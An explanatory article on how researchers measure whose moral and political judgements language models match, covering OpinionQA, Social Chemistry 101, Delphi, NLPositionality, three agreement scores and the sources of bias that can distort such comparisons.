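# Whose Moral Judgements Language Models Reflect: Evidence by Age, Income, Education and Other Demographic Groups

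## How agreement between a model and a group of people is measured

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on language models, moral questions such as whether to report a neighbour, how to treat a friend who lied, or how to discipline a child. People disagree about these questions, to some extent along lines of age, income, education, ethnicity and religion. Since 2023 several research teams have put the same questions to models and to people to find out which groups' judgements the models' answers resemble most. Their results depend a good deal on how they compare the answers.

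*What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) reports a survey in which the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 8,937 adults whether spanking children is morally wrong, morally acceptable or not a moral issue. Among adults under 30, 35% chose "morally wrong", 34% "morally acceptable" and 30% "not a moral issue". Among those aged 65 and over, the shares were 18%, 35% and 46%. A model that answers "morally wrong" therefore agrees with about a third of the younger group and fewer than a fifth of the older group, while a model that answers "not a moral issue" agrees with more of the older group. "Morally acceptable" is about equally popular with both, but a model that gives this answer still disagrees with about two thirds of each.

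The direction of the age difference also varies by question. Older adults are less likely than younger adults to condemn spanking, extreme wealth or the death penalty, but more likely to condemn pornography (67% against 45%) and homosexuality (46% against 30%). A model that was uniformly strict or lenient would therefore resemble neither age group. Some religious groups differ more than age groups do. For example, 50% of atheists call spanking wrong, compared with 9% of White evangelical Protestants.

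Agreement with a group is how close a model's answers come to the group's answers to the same questions. Researchers usually call this "alignment", a word that elsewhere in the field means that a model is safe or does what its developers intend. Agreement doesn't imply either, or that the model is morally right. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) warns that closer agreement with some groups could mean matching racist views.

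### How human views get into a model

Developers build a model in stages, and people's views enter at each one. They first train it on a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet, with the sole aim of predicting that text well. This produces a base model, whose moral answers reflect the views of the people who wrote the text. Developers then train the base model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, which makes it an instruction-tuned model.

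Much of this further training relies on annotators, paid or unpaid people who label or rate items for a dataset. They compare answers to a prompt, and the training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes one exercise in which participants ranked a model's answers and then rated six criteria for a good answer, from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this"). They could also write their own criteria.

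Developers add their own views through written guidelines. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents OpenAI's guidelines as a formal framework for how its models should behave. OpenAI has also revised the guidelines in response to opinions it collected from more than 1,000 people around the world, though it concedes that no single set of behaviours is likely to suit everyone.

Researchers can compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version to see whether a lean towards some group came from the pretraining text or from later training. Tests of the finished assistant alone can't show this, or separate the annotators' influence from that of the people who wrote the guidelines.

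### The Social Chemistry 101 dataset

Some teams take the human judgements from opinion polls. Others use the everyday moral judgements collected in *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), which are based on about 104,000 one-sentence situations. Of these, 32,000 are titles of posts on the Reddit forum r/confessions, and 30,000 come from r/amitheasshole, another Reddit forum, where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Another 30,000 are sentences from ROCStories, a set of short stories about daily life, and 12,000 are headlines from the advice column Dear Abby.

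Crowd workers read each situation and wrote one to five rules of thumb, each a one-sentence judgement of an action, such as "It is good to be patient". The rules were meant to explain good and bad behaviour to a five-year-old and to make sense without the situation. The workers wrote 292,000 rules, which often conflict. In one situation, the narrator punches a friend who stole from them. One rule for it is that injuring people is wrong, and another is that wanting revenge is acceptable.

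Workers also labelled the rules on twelve attributes, including how good or bad the action is, how much cultural pressure surrounds it and how many people probably agree with the rule. The 137 workers were far from representative of the United States. 89% identified as white and 7% as Black, and 94% had spent ten or more years in the country. About 85% were between 21 and 49 years old, so only about 20 workers were outside that age range.

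Most rules have labels from only one worker, so they can't be used to compare groups. But 400 rules each have labels from 50 workers, and Forbes and colleagues used these to test whether a worker's background predicted the labels. Women, city dwellers and more educated workers estimated slightly higher agreement with the rules. Income had a barely detectable association with the estimates, and age had no significant one. The age result is weaker evidence that older and younger workers agree than it looks, because the analysis fitted one age effect to all 400 rules together. If older workers gave higher estimates on some rules and lower ones on others, the differences would cancel out. Pew's respondents show age differences in both directions.

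### Own judgement, perceived norm and answering for someone else

For the agreement label, workers estimated what portion of people probably agree with a rule, choosing from under 1%, 5–25%, about 50%, 75–90% and over 90%. They did not report whether they agreed themselves. The label therefore records a perceived norm, meaning what someone thinks other people approve of, whereas Pew's spanking question asked for people's own judgement. *Perceived Social Norms and Information Disclosure* (2026), a theoretical economics paper, also distinguishes a person's own assessment of what is appropriate from their belief about other people's assessments.

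The accuracy of a perceived norm is easy to check. In Pew's survey, 23% of US adults called spanking morally wrong, so anyone who picks "5–25%" when asked what portion of Americans think so is correct, whatever their own view of spanking. If a model also picks "5–25%", it agrees with the groups that estimate public opinion well, but the match is weak evidence about whose values it shares.

The two kinds of answer do overlap. Citing earlier research, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) note in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* that people tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions. An estimate of the public's view therefore partly reflects the estimator's own. The design of Social Chemistry 101 may have strengthened this effect. When workers labelled how good or bad an action was, they had to transcribe the rule's verdict as written, and Forbes and colleagues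 intended them to express any disagreement through the agreement estimate.

In the theoretical model of *Perceived Social Norms and Information Disclosure*, people's beliefs about others stay closer to the common starting expectation than their own judgements do. If that holds in practice, two groups would differ less in the norms they perceive than in their own judgements, and a study of perceived norms would understate how much their moral judgements differ.

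Beliefs about what others do also differ from beliefs about what others think people ought to do. The *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) summarise this distinction, which was made by Bicchieri, a theorist of social norms. Someone may expect most drivers to speed and still believe that most people disapprove of speeding.

Researchers can also use demographic prompting, in which the prompt tells the model to answer as a member of a particular group would, such as a 70-year-old or a Catholic. This tests how well the model can imitate the group. Santurkar and colleagues point out that a model could do well at this for several groups that disagree with one another, since it can change its answer for each group. Without such an instruction, the model has one set of answers, and the groups whose own answers are closest to these make up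 its default profile.

### Three scores

Once the answers are in, researchers need a number for how close they are. Three scores are common.

Galarnyk and colleagues, who compared 11 models with 100 US annotators, use the distance from a group's most frequent answer and call it ADA-Met, short for Absolute Distance Alignment Metric. They number five ordered options from A = 0 to E = 4. For question $i$, with $m_i$ the model's answer and $\text{mode}(H_i)$ the most frequent answer in group $H$, the distance is

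$$d_i = |\,\text{mode}(H_i) - m_i\,|$$

The score is the average distance between the model's answer and the group's over all questions, and a lower score means closer agreement. If two options tie for most frequent, the score uses their mean, so a tie between B (1) and C (2) counts as 1.5. A refusal to answer counts as a distance of 4. This is harsh, because when a group's most frequent answer is C, the furthest the model can be by answering is two steps. But the penalty is the same for every group, so refusals alone can't make a model look closer to the young than to the old.

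Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, use the Pearson correlation, which measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. For each item they take the mean rating $g_i$ within a group and set it beside the model's answer $m_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

Here $\bar g$ and $\bar m$ are the averages over all items. A value of 1 means a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means no linear relation. The group means can differ noticeably even on ordinary matters. On a scale where negative numbers mean bad, women in the study rated "telling a woman what to do" at −1.33 and men rated it at −0.38.

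The remaining score compares whole response distributions: the share of a group's answers, or of a model's probability, that falls on each option. Santurkar and colleagues, who brought it to opinion polls, read off the probability the model gives to each option instead of recording one answer. They then compute the Wasserstein distance $W$, also known as the earth mover's distance. Picture each distribution as piles of earth on a row of numbered spots. $W$ is the least work that turns one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the number of steps it travels. With $N$ options the largest possible distance is $N-1$, so the score for a question is

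$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

and 1 means identical distributions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this measure the standard one in the field.

This measure takes into account how far a model's answer is from the group's. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is rated closer to them than one that answers "not at all", whereas a measure that ignores the order of the options treats the two models as equally wrong. However, this measure assumes that all steps between options are the same size. With the agreement estimates in Social Chemistry 101, it treats the step from "about 50%" to "75–90%" as equal to the step from "75–90%" to "over 90%".

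The score also works only if the answer options have an order, and Pew's three answers on spanking have none. For that question, one can instead use total variation, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. Total variation between the youngest and oldest adults is about 17%.

### A worked example

Suppose a model and two groups of ten people judge an action on a scale from A (very bad) to E (very good), and the model answers D with full confidence.

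| | Younger people | Older people | Older people, after one moves from E to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers A, B, C, D, E | 0, 0, 2, 5, 3 | 0, 2, 1, 3, 4 | 0, 2, 1, 4, 3 |
| Distance from most frequent answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wasserstein score | 0.875 | 0.775 | 0.80 |
| Mean position (A = 0, E = 4) | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

The younger group's most frequent answer is D, so its distance from the model is 0. The older group's is E, one step away. For the Wasserstein score, $W$ is the average number of steps people would have to move to reach D. Five of the ten younger people are one step away, so $W = 5/10 = 0.5$ and the score is $1 - 0.5/4 = 0.875$. Among the ten older people, two are two steps away and five are one step away, for a total of nine steps, so $W = 0.9$ and the score is 0.775.

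If one of the ten older people switches from E to D, the older group's most frequent answer becomes D, and the gap on the score based on the most frequent answer disappears. The Wasserstein gap shrinks by only a quarter, from 0.10 (0.875 against 0.775) to 0.075 (0.875 against 0.80). When two options are nearly tied, as often happens in small groups, the most frequent answer depends on one or two people.

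The Wasserstein score is also easy to misread, because a low score can mean either that a model leans away from a group or only that the group is divided and the model's answers are not. Here, the model scores lower with the older group because older people disagree more among themselves. D is the best single answer for that group, since E would score 0.725 and C 0.675. If the model had spread its probability exactly as the older people spread their answers, it would have scored 1 with them and 0.90 with the younger group, which is higher than the younger group's score when the model puts all its probability on D.

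The two scores can rank the same answers differently on real data. Pew Research Center's *Almost half of Americans say people have gotten ruder* reports that 89% of adults aged 65 and over, but only 38% of those under 30, consider cursing aloud in public rarely or never acceptable. The answer options are ordered, and among all adults 2% chose "always acceptable", 9% "usually", 23% "sometimes", 27% "rarely" and 38% "never" (Pew Research Center, 2025). "Never" is the most frequent answer, so a model that answers "never" is at distance 0 from the public and one that answers "rarely" is at distance 1. But the Wasserstein score is higher for "rarely", at about 0.79 against 0.73 for "never", because a third of the public chose "sometimes" or an option closer to "always".

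Correlation is calculated across many items, and a constant shift in the answers doesn't change it. Suppose a model answers B, D, C, E to four questions, and everyone in one group answers A, C, B, D. The group is one step stricter every time, but the correlation is 1. Everyone in a second group answers B, D, D, D, which matches the model on two questions and misses by one step on the others. Its correlation with the model is about 0.77. The stricter group therefore ranks first by correlation and second by both other scores. Correlation suits a researcher who wants to know whether a model and a group put actions in the same order from worst to best, but it can't show whether a model is too permissive for older users.

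None of the three scores has a built-in threshold for a meaningful gap. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) provides a baseline by splitting the human sample in two and measuring how far apart the halves are. On a questionnaire about belief in a just world, the halves were 0.05 apart by Wasserstein distance, while answers simulated with language models were 0.19 from the human answers on average. The distance for simulated answers ranged from 0.04 to 0.36, depending on how the researchers configured the simulation. On a questionnaire about gut feelings, the figures were much closer, at 0.03 for the halves and 0.07 for the models.

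The same check shows that the age gap in the worked example is no larger than the average gap from a random split. The younger and older groups lie 0.4 steps apart, while randomly dividing the same twenty people into two groups of ten gives an average gap of about 0.44 steps.

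## American opinion polls: the OpinionQA study

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues published the first large comparison of language models' opinions with those of demographic groups, and their method became the usual way to put survey questions to models. Their main finding was that training on human feedback moved OpenAI's models towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthier Americans. Researchers still use the questions and dispute this finding. The nine models tested date from 2020 to 2022 and are long superseded, so their scores can't show how a current chatbot leans.

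### Questions, models and letters

Santurkar and colleagues built the OpinionQA dataset from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 polls that Pew ran between 2017 and 2021. Pew ran the polls with its American Trends Panel, a standing group of about 10,000 people whom it recruits through randomly chosen home addresses. Between about 2,500 and 10,200 people answered each poll. Pew also records their age, income, education, religion, marital status, party and other traits, so the researchers could calculate how answers were distributed within each of 60 groups.

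OpinionQA tests agreement on social and political opinion in general, and only a small part of it concerns moral judgement. One moral question asks whether it is acceptable for a white person to darken their skin with makeup for a Halloween costume. However, 198 questions concern news, social media and privacy, compared with 12 on religion, 10 on sexuality and 4 on abortion. Others are about the respondent's own life, such as how many of the guns in their home they keep loaded, and do not apply to a model.

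Four of the models were base models: ada and davinci from OpenAI, and j1-grande and j1-jumbo from AI21 Labs. The other five had further training on human demonstrations or ratings. These were AI21's j1-grande-v2-beta and OpenAI's text-ada-001, text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

Each prompt gave a question and its lettered options and ended with "Answer:". The researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each letter as the next piece of text, then rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. When asked how much the ease of legally obtaining guns contributes to gun violence, for example, text-davinci-003 gave about 0.55 to "a great deal", 0.45 to "a fair amount" and almost nothing to the other two options. The researchers compared the model's distributions with people's answers using the Wasserstein score, on which 1 means identical, and averaged the scores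 over all questions.

### Which groups the models agreed with

No model's answers closely matched the American public's. Most models' answers were about as close to the public's as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change are to each other, and each of the 60 demographic groups was closer to the general public than any model was.

In that last comparison, a model that gives confident answers loses points whenever the people it is compared with are divided. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one option. To find out whether the model was unrepresentative or only too uniform, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened the distributions of ideological groups until nearly everyone in a group gave its most popular answer. On contentious topics, the model's answers were close to the sharpened distributions for liberals and moderates. For instance, it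 gave Joe Biden over 99% approval, while a smaller majority of Democrats approved of him.

The table shows scores for the base model davinci and for text-davinci-003, the most recent of the tuned models. The last two columns are from a rerun with the answer options in random order.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | davinci, shuffled | text-davinci-003, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.811 | 0.674 |
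| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.790 | 0.692 |
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.684 | 0.810 | 0.664 |
| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.716 | 0.784 | 0.703 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.700 | 0.810 | 0.690 |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.779 | 0.673 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.792 | 0.639 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.782 | 0.708 |

At every step up the income scale, agreement falls with davinci and rises with text-davinci-003. The same reversal occurs with education, where it is larger.

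The "shift towards" wealthier and more educated people is a change in ranking, though. Text-davinci-003's answers are further from every group's than those of the base model, davinci, but the difference is smallest for liberal, educated and well-off people. Even for postgraduates, agreement is 0.716, compared with 0.775 for davinci. The gaps between groups are also small. On a question with four options, the income gap of 0.016 is equivalent to about one person in twenty changing their answer by one step. The education gap is twice as large as the income gap, and the gap between liberals and very conservative people is nearly four times as large.

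Not every developer's training had this effect. AI21's j1-grande scored 0.825 with the lowest income group and 0.794 with the highest, and its tuned version scored 0.813 and 0.790, so the score was higher with the poorer group both before and after tuning. OpenAI's models don't allow such a clean before-and-after comparison, because text-davinci-003 improves on text-davinci-002, which was built from a base model other than davinci. Some of the difference between the columns could come from that.

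Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the annotators may be responsible, because the groups that OpenAI's tuned models favoured resemble the people who rated answers for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. Those raters were mostly young, white or Southeast Asian, and college-educated, and almost none were 65 or over. The researchers couldn't confirm this explanation because OpenAI had not published the data behind its commercial models.

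The explanation fits income and education better than age. The age gap narrows after tuning, whereas a lack of older annotators should have widened it. Davinci scores 0.025 lower with people over 65 than with those under 30, and text-davinci-003 only 0.002 lower, or 0.017 with shuffled options. The lower scores with older people therefore seem to originate before any annotator rates an answer.

Santurkar and colleagues give people over 65, widowed people and Mormons as examples of groups that all the models represent poorly. The base models' scores support this. Davinci, for example, scores 0.777 with widowed people and 0.795 with those who never married, and 0.769 with Mormons and 0.787 with Protestants. The evidence from text-davinci-003 is much weaker, because that model agrees slightly more with Mormons (0.696) than with Protestants (0.694), and slightly more with people over 65 than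 with those aged 50 to 64. The finding about age is stronger when the answer options are shuffled, because people over 65 then have the lowest score of the four age groups with all nine models.

### The favoured group changes with the topic

An average over 1,498 questions can hide large differences between subjects, so the researchers divided the questions into 23 topics and found the best-matching group for each. They then calculated how often that group was also the best match overall, averaging over traits such as income, religion and ideology. The two coincided on between 39% of topics, for text-ada-001, and 62%, for ada, with text-davinci-003 at 57.5%. Even text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which lean liberal in general, matched conservatives best on religion. The tuned models were more consistent on education, matching highly educated people best on most topics.

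Some of this variation is probably noise. With only 12 questions on religion and gaps between groups of a few hundredths, a handful of questions can decide which group comes first. Even so, a model's overall score is not enough to tell whose views it reflects on a specific topic such as sexual ethics.

### Do the models respond to the question or to the letter A?

A model might favour an option because of its letter or its place in the list. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested this with 43 models and 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau uses to collect facts such as sex, income and health insurance. They kept the letters in alphabetical order but changed the order of the answers, so an unbiased model would choose A no more often than any other letter. All the models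 deviated substantially from this, the smaller ones most, and tuning did not reduce the bias. Reversing the two answers to the question about sex could change the responses of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from mostly male to mostly female.

The researchers then averaged each model's answers over the possible orders, which cancels the bias. After averaging, the base models gave every option about the same probability, whatever the question. Tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were still closer to a uniform distribution than to the census. The best of them, GPT-4, was closer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

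This matters for comparisons between groups because a model that answers at random still scores higher with some groups than with others. Suppose it gives each of four options a probability of 25%. One group's answers split 30, 25, 25 and 20%, and another's 60, 20, 15 and 5%. The model's Wasserstein score is 0.95 with the first group and 0.72 with the second.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with Pew's opinion questions, on which a model might be more likely to have a settled answer than on its sex or income. The most evenly spread answers come from people with the lowest incomes among income groups, moderates among ideological groups, and Protestants and Catholics among religious groups. These are the groups that the base models in the 2023 study agreed with most. People over 65 and the widowed give the least evenly spread answers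 among age and marital-status groups. The model ada has 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) against davinci's 175 billion, yet it had the highest agreement with the public of all nine models when the options were shuffled. A score that rewards evenly spread answers would easily explain this result, which is hard to explain if the score measures how well a model has absorbed American opinion.

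This objection is strong for the base models but much weaker for the shift after human feedback. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift could also be an artefact, but they did not test the OpenAI models that showed it in their Pew experiment because of the cost. Text-davinci-003 also doesn't fit the explanation. Its answers are far from uniform, and it agrees least with the low-income group, which uniform answers would match best.

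Santurkar and colleagues had already tested for this problem by shuffling the answer options. They used one random order per question, which is a weaker correction than averaging over all orders. Even so, shuffling means that a preference for a letter favours different answers in different questions, so it is unlikely to produce a steady tilt towards postgraduates. The reversal persisted in this test. Text-davinci-003 still scored higher with the top income group than with the lowest (0.692 against 0.674), and its education gap grew slightly.

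The scores are far less stable than the ranking of the groups. Shuffling lowered text-davinci-002's agreement with the top income group from 0.764 to 0.714, a change about eight times the gap between its scores for the top and bottom income groups. In another check, adding a sentence that asked the model to read the question carefully and select one option raised davinci's score with people over 65 from 0.771 to 0.819, but that group still had the lowest score of the age groups. The order of groups within one model is therefore more trustworthy than a difference of a few hundredths between two models, which means little unless the prompts were identical.

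### Forced choices and free answers

Reading only the letters also means that the model has to choose an answer. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) used the Political Compass Test to study what happens without that restriction. The test is an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", and four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

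When the researchers presented the four answers without requiring a choice, none of the ten models tested picked one every time. A version of Mistral 7B chose most often, for 76% of the propositions, and three of the four GPT models never did. The researchers read 100 of the responses that did not count as a choice. Of these, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 included arguments for both sides. In the letter-based test, by contrast, OpenAI's text-davinci models put only 2–4% of their probability on the option to refuse, a low figure that seems to result from the format.

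Röttger and colleagues then compared forced choices with free text from two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. They used ten wordings to request the free text, asking for a blog post or an opinion piece, for example. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model moved the other way on any proposition. Some of the apparent opinions may therefore reflect a tendency to agree with whatever a multiple-choice question proposes. Most of the changes made the answers more right-wing on economics and more libertarian on social questions.

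Small differences in prompt wording also changed the models' answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten such wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 propositions and Mistral on 14.

The experiment is limited as a criticism of OpinionQA because it didn't compare the models with any demographic group, and its requests for free text still told the model to take a clear stance, which few users do. But if about a third of a model's answers reverse when the format changes, the groups its answers match most closely could change too. Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their results apply to ordinary conversation. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the way people use them and limiting any claim to that setting.

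### Newer models and the same polls

Later work supports the finding that tuned models are further from the public than base models. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) put 59 questions from one of the 15 polls, on economic inequality, to three recent base models and their tuned versions. To avoid letter bias, they had the models reply to an interviewer in free text and used another model to match each reply to one of Pew's options. The base version was closer to the human answers in every comparison. For the largest pair, two 32-billion-parameter Olmo models, the average distance was 0.44 steps for the base model and 0.64 for the tuned one. The tuned models' replies were also 8 to 14 times more similar to one another in wording.

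When the researchers asked the models to estimate what percentage of people chose each option, the result was mostly the reverse. The tuned models were usually more accurate, and Claude Opus 4.6, which they tested only on this task, was the most accurate. A model can evidently estimate public opinion well and still give answers that are far from it.

The political lean has also persisted in at least one later OpenAI model. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports an OpinionQA test of GPT-4.1 (2025) that used the same letter-based method. The model scored 0.709 with Democrats and 0.662 with Republicans, a gap of 0.047, compared with 0.039 for text-davinci-003. The test compared only parties and ideologies, so it can't show whether the tilt towards richer and more educated people has also persisted.

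Such a lean could come from the annotators who rate answers during training. Developers often train a separate reward model to predict which answers annotators will prefer, and use its scores to train the assistant. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) applied OpinionQA to several reward models and found that each demographic group had a similar rank with all of them. The human ratings behind these models could share a lean, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that near-uniform answers also produce the same ranking across models, so the similarity alone doesn't establish that annotators are the cause.

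Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested the effect of unbalanced training data directly. They selected OpinionQA questions on which two groups have different majority answers, including 200 that divide Democrats from Republicans and 156 that divide people by education. They trained three small base models on reworded versions of some of these questions, with anywhere from 0 to 100% of the answers coming from one group. The models usually became more one-sided than the data, so if 70% of the training answers came from one group, the model typically gave that group's answer on more than 70% of the questions where it matched either group. The lean also spread, more weakly, to questions outside the training data. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their lean stayed close to the proportions in the data.

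A modest imbalance among annotators could therefore cause a noticeable shift. Such a shift was easier to produce in the experiment than it would be in practice, because the models were trained on survey answers, whereas much of the feedback developers collect has nothing to do with politics or morality. But a lean can spread even when the training data contains no opinions. Liu and colleagues took models with a known lean, collected their answers to 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets, one of them mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models picked up some of the lean in every case.

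## Everyday conduct judged by volunteers in 87 countries

Few of OpinionQA's questions concern morality, and all its respondents live in the United States. Also in 2023, Santy and colleagues published the first large comparison of models' everyday moral judgements with those of demographic groups, using volunteers from around the world. They concluded that the datasets and models they tested agree most with people who are Western, White, college-educated and young. The newest model they tested was the original GPT-4, so the results no longer describe current chatbots. They remain useful because they show how easily a small sample can make a model appear to disagree with a demographic group.

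In social research, a person's positionality is the perspective that comes with their background, identity and experience. Santy and colleagues extend the term to datasets and models, whose labels or answers may match some groups' judgements more closely than others'. A model can have positionality in this sense without holding any views. The researchers attribute these differences in agreement to developers' choices of language, text and annotators. For example, a US team that collects American insults may build a filter that misses "presstitute", an Indian term of abuse for journalists.

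### Why the researchers used volunteers

Many datasets of human judgements come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where most workers live in the United States or India. To reach more countries, Santy and colleagues used LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments without pay, usually to learn something about themselves. They cite earlier evidence that volunteers with this motive give better data than paid workers. The site also let them keep collecting ratings for over a year at no cost. The moral test opened in April 2022 under the title "Could you live with an AI and its morals?" At the end, participants saw how often they had agreed with an AI system and with people like themselves.

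In the moral task, 612 people gave 11,294 ratings. A separate hate-speech task brought the total to 1,096 people from 87 countries. Each participant in the moral task saw 25 actions from Social Chemistry 101, such as "questioning your sexual orientation", and rated them from "very bad" to "very good". The instructions asked for participants' own ethical views, so the ratings don't measure perceived norms. Participants could also give their age, education, religion, native language and other details. Only people in the United States saw the question about ethnicity, so the results for Black and White participants describe Americans.

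Santy and colleagues chose the 300 actions from those on which Social Chemistry's workers had expected only about half of people to agree, and balanced them across moral themes such as fairness, loyalty and authority. The actions are therefore not a cross-section of everyday conduct. Choosing controversial actions makes differences between groups easier to find, but those differences are probably smaller on less controversial actions.

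A weakness of the design is that after every rating, participants saw how the AI system and other people from their own country had judged the same action. This may have drawn their later ratings towards those of their compatriots or the system.

The researchers then correlated each group's average ratings with Social Chemistry's original labels, GPT-4's answers and the output of a model called Delphi.

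### Delphi, a model trained to give moral verdicts

Delphi takes a short description of an action and returns a moral verdict. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) report that it labels "helping a friend" good and "helping a friend spread fake news" bad. They trained an existing language model with 11 billion parameters on 1.7 million moral judgements from earlier datasets. More than 1.4 million of these came from Social Chemistry, and over four fifths of that dataset's examples were used for training. Most of the 300 actions on which Santy and colleagues tested Delphi were therefore probably in its training data. Even so, its verdicts had a correlation of only 0.61 with the judgements of people from English-speaking countries, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4.

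Delphi opened to the public as a website in October 2021. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors soon got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal judgements from it, and that the developers added disclaimers within days. Delphi also rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, which the article describes as a bias in favour of the rich.

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal account of the project, describes Delphi more narrowly, as a system that predicts the moral judgements of US participants. Its verdicts match those of crowd workers on 92.8% of new examples, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. But most of these workers were educated, white Americans, so the score measures agreement with a narrow population. For example, Delphi calls eating with the left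 hand normal in India and Sri Lanka, where people consider it unclean.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether Delphi affirms human rights for everyone, using statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to affirm these rights in 1.3% of cases overall, but in 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class, such as homeless people. This test measured how Delphi judges statements about poor people, not whether its judgements match theirs. Santy and colleagues did not ask about income, so their study provides no evidence on whether the judgements match either.

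*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) gave Delphi questionnaires designed for people. Delphi's answers fitted liberal Western views, ranking care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. The paper calls this a markedly incomplete description of morality, even for English-speaking North America.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) disputes the preprint's description of Delphi's training judgements as diverse. It points out that all the source datasets drew at least partly on Reddit, whose users are younger and more often male than the general population. In the datasets that describe their annotators, the annotators are overwhelmingly white and American.

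Talat and colleagues' more fundamental objection, in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), is to averaging moral judgements at all. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the errors tend to cancel out and the average comes close to the true weight. They argue that moral questions have no such measurable answer, so the average is often just the prevailing view. Returning this view as a model's verdict amounts to telling people what they ought to do, even if the developers only meant to describe what people think.

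In the 2025 account, Jiang and colleagues concede that their annotators represent a limited part of the population, and they say that Delphi is not fit to guide anyone's decisions. They also cite research in law, anthropology and psychology that finds important similarities between people's moral systems, which would give a model some common ground to learn. This defence is reasonable for verdicts on killing or theft, but much weaker for the 300 actions in Santy and colleagues' test, which they chose because people were likely to disagree about them.

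### Which groups GPT-4 agreed with

The table shows GPT-4's correlation with some of the groups and the number of ratings each group gave. Each participant's country is the one where they had lived longest.

| Group | Ratings | Correlation with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-high school | 406 | 0.59 |
| High school | 2,183 | 0.64 |
| College | 4,489 | 0.69 |
| Graduate school | 1,116 | 0.69 |
| Professional school | 460 | 0.49 |
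| PhD | 709 | 0.61 |
| Aged 20–30 | 4,066 | 0.70 |
| Aged 60–70 | 204 | 0.60 |
| White | 3,102 | 0.70 |
| Black | 465 | 0.57 |
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.74 |
| Confucian countries | 528 | 0.74 |
| Latin American countries | 281 | 0.47 |

Agreement increases with education up to college, but it is lower among people with a PhD than among those who finished only high school, and lowest among people who went to professional school. The lean towards college graduates is therefore not a general lean towards more educated people.

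"Western" is also a poor description of the countries GPT-4 agreed with most. The Confucian cluster, which includes China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, tied with the English-speaking cluster, and both scored higher than Protestant Europe (0.67) and Catholic Europe (0.68). When the researchers grouped people by where they lived at the time, the Confucian cluster scored higher than the English-speaking one, at 0.77 against 0.73. GPT-4 agreed with Muslims (0.72) almost as much as with Christians (0.73).

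Non-binary people's judgements correlated less strongly with GPT-4, Delphi and the Social Chemistry labels than men's and women's judgements did. Non-native English speakers also had lower correlations with all three than native speakers did. With GPT-4, the correlation was 0.64 for non-native speakers and 0.71 for native speakers.

Santy and colleagues tested whether each correlation differs from zero, and most clearly do. These tests don't compare groups with each other, so they can't show that agreement is unequal.

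### Small groups have lower correlations

Many of the groups with low correlations are also small, and this alone would lower their scores, because the average of a few people's ratings depends heavily on who happened to answer. In an extreme case, non-binary participants gave "telling a woman what to do" an average of −0.33, close to the men's, but the variance was 4.33, against 0.55 among men. On a scale from −2 to 2, these figures are possible only if three people answered and one chose "very good", one "bad" and one "very bad". With three different people, the average could easily have been far from −0.33.

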